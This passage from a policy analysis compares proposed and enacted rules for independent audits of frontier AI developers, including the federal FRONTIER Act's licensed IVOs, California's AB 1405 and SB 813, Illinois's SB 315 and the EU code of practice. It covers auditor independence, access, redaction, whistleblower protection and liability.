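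The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers it classes as "large" to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those it classes as "very large" would also need a licensed IVO to judge continuously whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. This second audit covers the gap between compliance and adequacy that Homewood and colleagues identified.

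An IVO would have a right of access to the developer's staff, systems, unredacted records and anything else it reasonably needed. Its work would include models that only the developer's staff use. The developer could impose security rules, but the IVO's report would have to describe any important limit on its access. These provisions would do more to raise coverage and detection than any other American rules.

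The bill does less to keep IVOs honest, because each developer would choose and pay its own. Licensing is meant to compensate for this. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license only organisations that had shown their independence from the industry, and would have to revoke a licence if, for example, an IVO's methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

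The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill doesn't require a set number of these checks, and an official with no staff for them might never order one. The bill bars IVOs from knowingly misleading in a report but sets no fine for doing so. The main penalty would be losing the licence, alongside any penalties under general laws against lying to the federal government.

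It would also be hard to show that an IVO had lied. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who wanted to please a developer could overstate the benefits, and a second team would have trouble proving that the auditor didn't believe the estimate.

#### What follows from a bad report

At least every six months, the IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before officials saw the findings. The developer would have to describe within 14 days what it had done or planned to do about the findings. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considered that enough.

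But the bill does not directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It could meet the deadline by replying that it intended to change nothing. The bill does order the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, which could close this gap. Developers that refuse access, fail to respond or break their own frameworks would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The maximum fine is about a fifth of daily revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, with revenue of $5 billion over three years.

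If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are much more likely to deter a large developer, but they cover only emergencies. The bill would also bar the government from using any other law to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

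#### Waiting for auditors

The bill's timetable depends on the supply of auditors. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would need an IVO a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. Even if Congress passed the bill this month and Commerce licensed an IVO on the day its rules came out, no developer would need one before the middle of 2028.

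Deadlines would start running for every developer once there was a single IVO, so all the largest developers might have to compete for the same one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. Congress would learn of a shortage from these reports, but only after it had appeared.

Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it also sets thresholds for revenue and spending. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

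### Other states and the European Union

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, already requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. PolicyRisk reports that Virginia has only ordered a study of whether a system of IVOs is feasible. New York has a framework similar to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach behind such laws, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims.

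The FRONTIER Act would probably override the Illinois audit requirement, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in auditing, transparency and incident reporting. It would also block much of what California's experts propose. California's register might survive, since it regulates auditors rather than developers. A single federal rule would spare developers overlapping audits, but if Commerce enforced it badly, no state could impose a stricter one.

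The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a looser approach. Companies that sign it agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators to test models that could pose the most serious risks. They can go without evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days. If they found nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Signing is optional, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

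| Rules | Who must have an audit | Who picks and pays | Access owed to auditors | What the public sees | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody | The developer | None | Auditors' details and methods | Nothing automatic |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending | The developer | Records, staff and systems that auditors reasonably need | A summary and a redacted report | Fines if the developer broke its own framework |
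| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The same, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report | A reply within 14 days; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign, for models with the most serious risks | The developer | Enough to test the model properly | Summaries where they help to reduce risk | The EU's AI Office can demand changes and seek fines |

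In every row, the developer picks the auditor. Legislators have been much more willing to give auditors access than to stop developers from choosing them, although the evidence from Gujarat is about how auditors are appointed and paid.

### Who gets to read the report

Reuters reported in October that a dispute over what evaluators may publish lay behind the industry's call for independent reviews. OpenAI, for example, has the right to approve what its assessors write.

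Under California's new laws, a customer could learn a lot about how an auditor works without learning whether the model is safe. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the auditee. SB 813 requires each IVO to report yearly to the state on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any developer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets, anything that would endanger security or privacy, and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms" as far as reasonably necessary to protect those mechanisms. Almost everything in a safety audit concerns such mechanisms, so a developer could try to use this exception to withhold the main findings. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction. The bill gives the auditor no such right,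 whereas Anthropic's voluntary terms let its more trusted evaluators dispute redactions in public. Under the bill, journalists also could not get the full report through a freedom of information request.

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, and staff may speak less openly to an auditor if they expect their words to be made public. One compromise, based on the accounting board's approach to quality control, is to keep a finding secret for a fixed period and publish it if the developer hasn't fixed the problem by then. The deadline would give the developer a reason to act.

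Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supports the mandatory audits in the federal FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, but it has not endorsed the whole bill. Its June proposal would have let developers release models without waiting for a late evaluation. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar told CalMatters that the company was encouraged by the California experts' report, but did not commit it to particular terms.

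### Protection for people who speak up

Employees often know about a fault before any auditor does, as OpenAI's staff did with the agents' message board. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The experts would extend this protection to contractors and former employees. The extension might also cover some outside auditors, depending on how lawmakers define a contractor.

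AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff only when they report that the auditor has broken the law's rules. If an auditor honestly reports a serious danger to a developer and the developer does nothing, the law would not protect an employee of the auditor who warned the state about the developer, because the auditor had broken no rules.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by sending the IVO's report straight to the government. It would also create a confidential channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident. But it has no section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, so an employee who used the channel would have to rely on state law or on staying anonymous, which may not be possible for long in a team of six people inside one company.

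### Whether an audit protects a developer in court

An early version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed this presumption, and under the final law, having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

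Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it is unclear what "mitigating factor" means here. If a developer faced a $500 million claim with a 50% chance of losing, and evidence of an audit cut that chance to 40%, the developer would save $50 million on average, many times the price of the audit. A weak audit could save as much as a thorough one unless the court looked closely at how the auditor worked. This would give a developer that chooses its own auditor another reason to prefer a lenient one.

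The rule could also work against developers. The fact that an audit took place is relevant whether or not the result was good. An injured person's lawyers could try to obtain the report, which the auditor must keep for ten years, and use it to show that the developer knew about the danger. Some developers might respond by fixing what the auditor found. Others might avoid audits, or ask for one so narrow that it was unlikely to find anything, which is easy while audits are voluntary.

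The FRONTIER Act would protect the auditor instead. People harmed in a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, unless they proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, because one lawsuit over a disaster that cost billions could close a nonprofit with a budget of $70 million. But the bill would protect a careless auditor as fully as a careful one. Congress could instead cap what an IVO might have to pay for gross negligence, so that a lawsuit would penalise it without bankrupting it. If Congress keeps the immunity as written, a careless auditor would mainly risk losing its licence, which makes regular back-checks more important.
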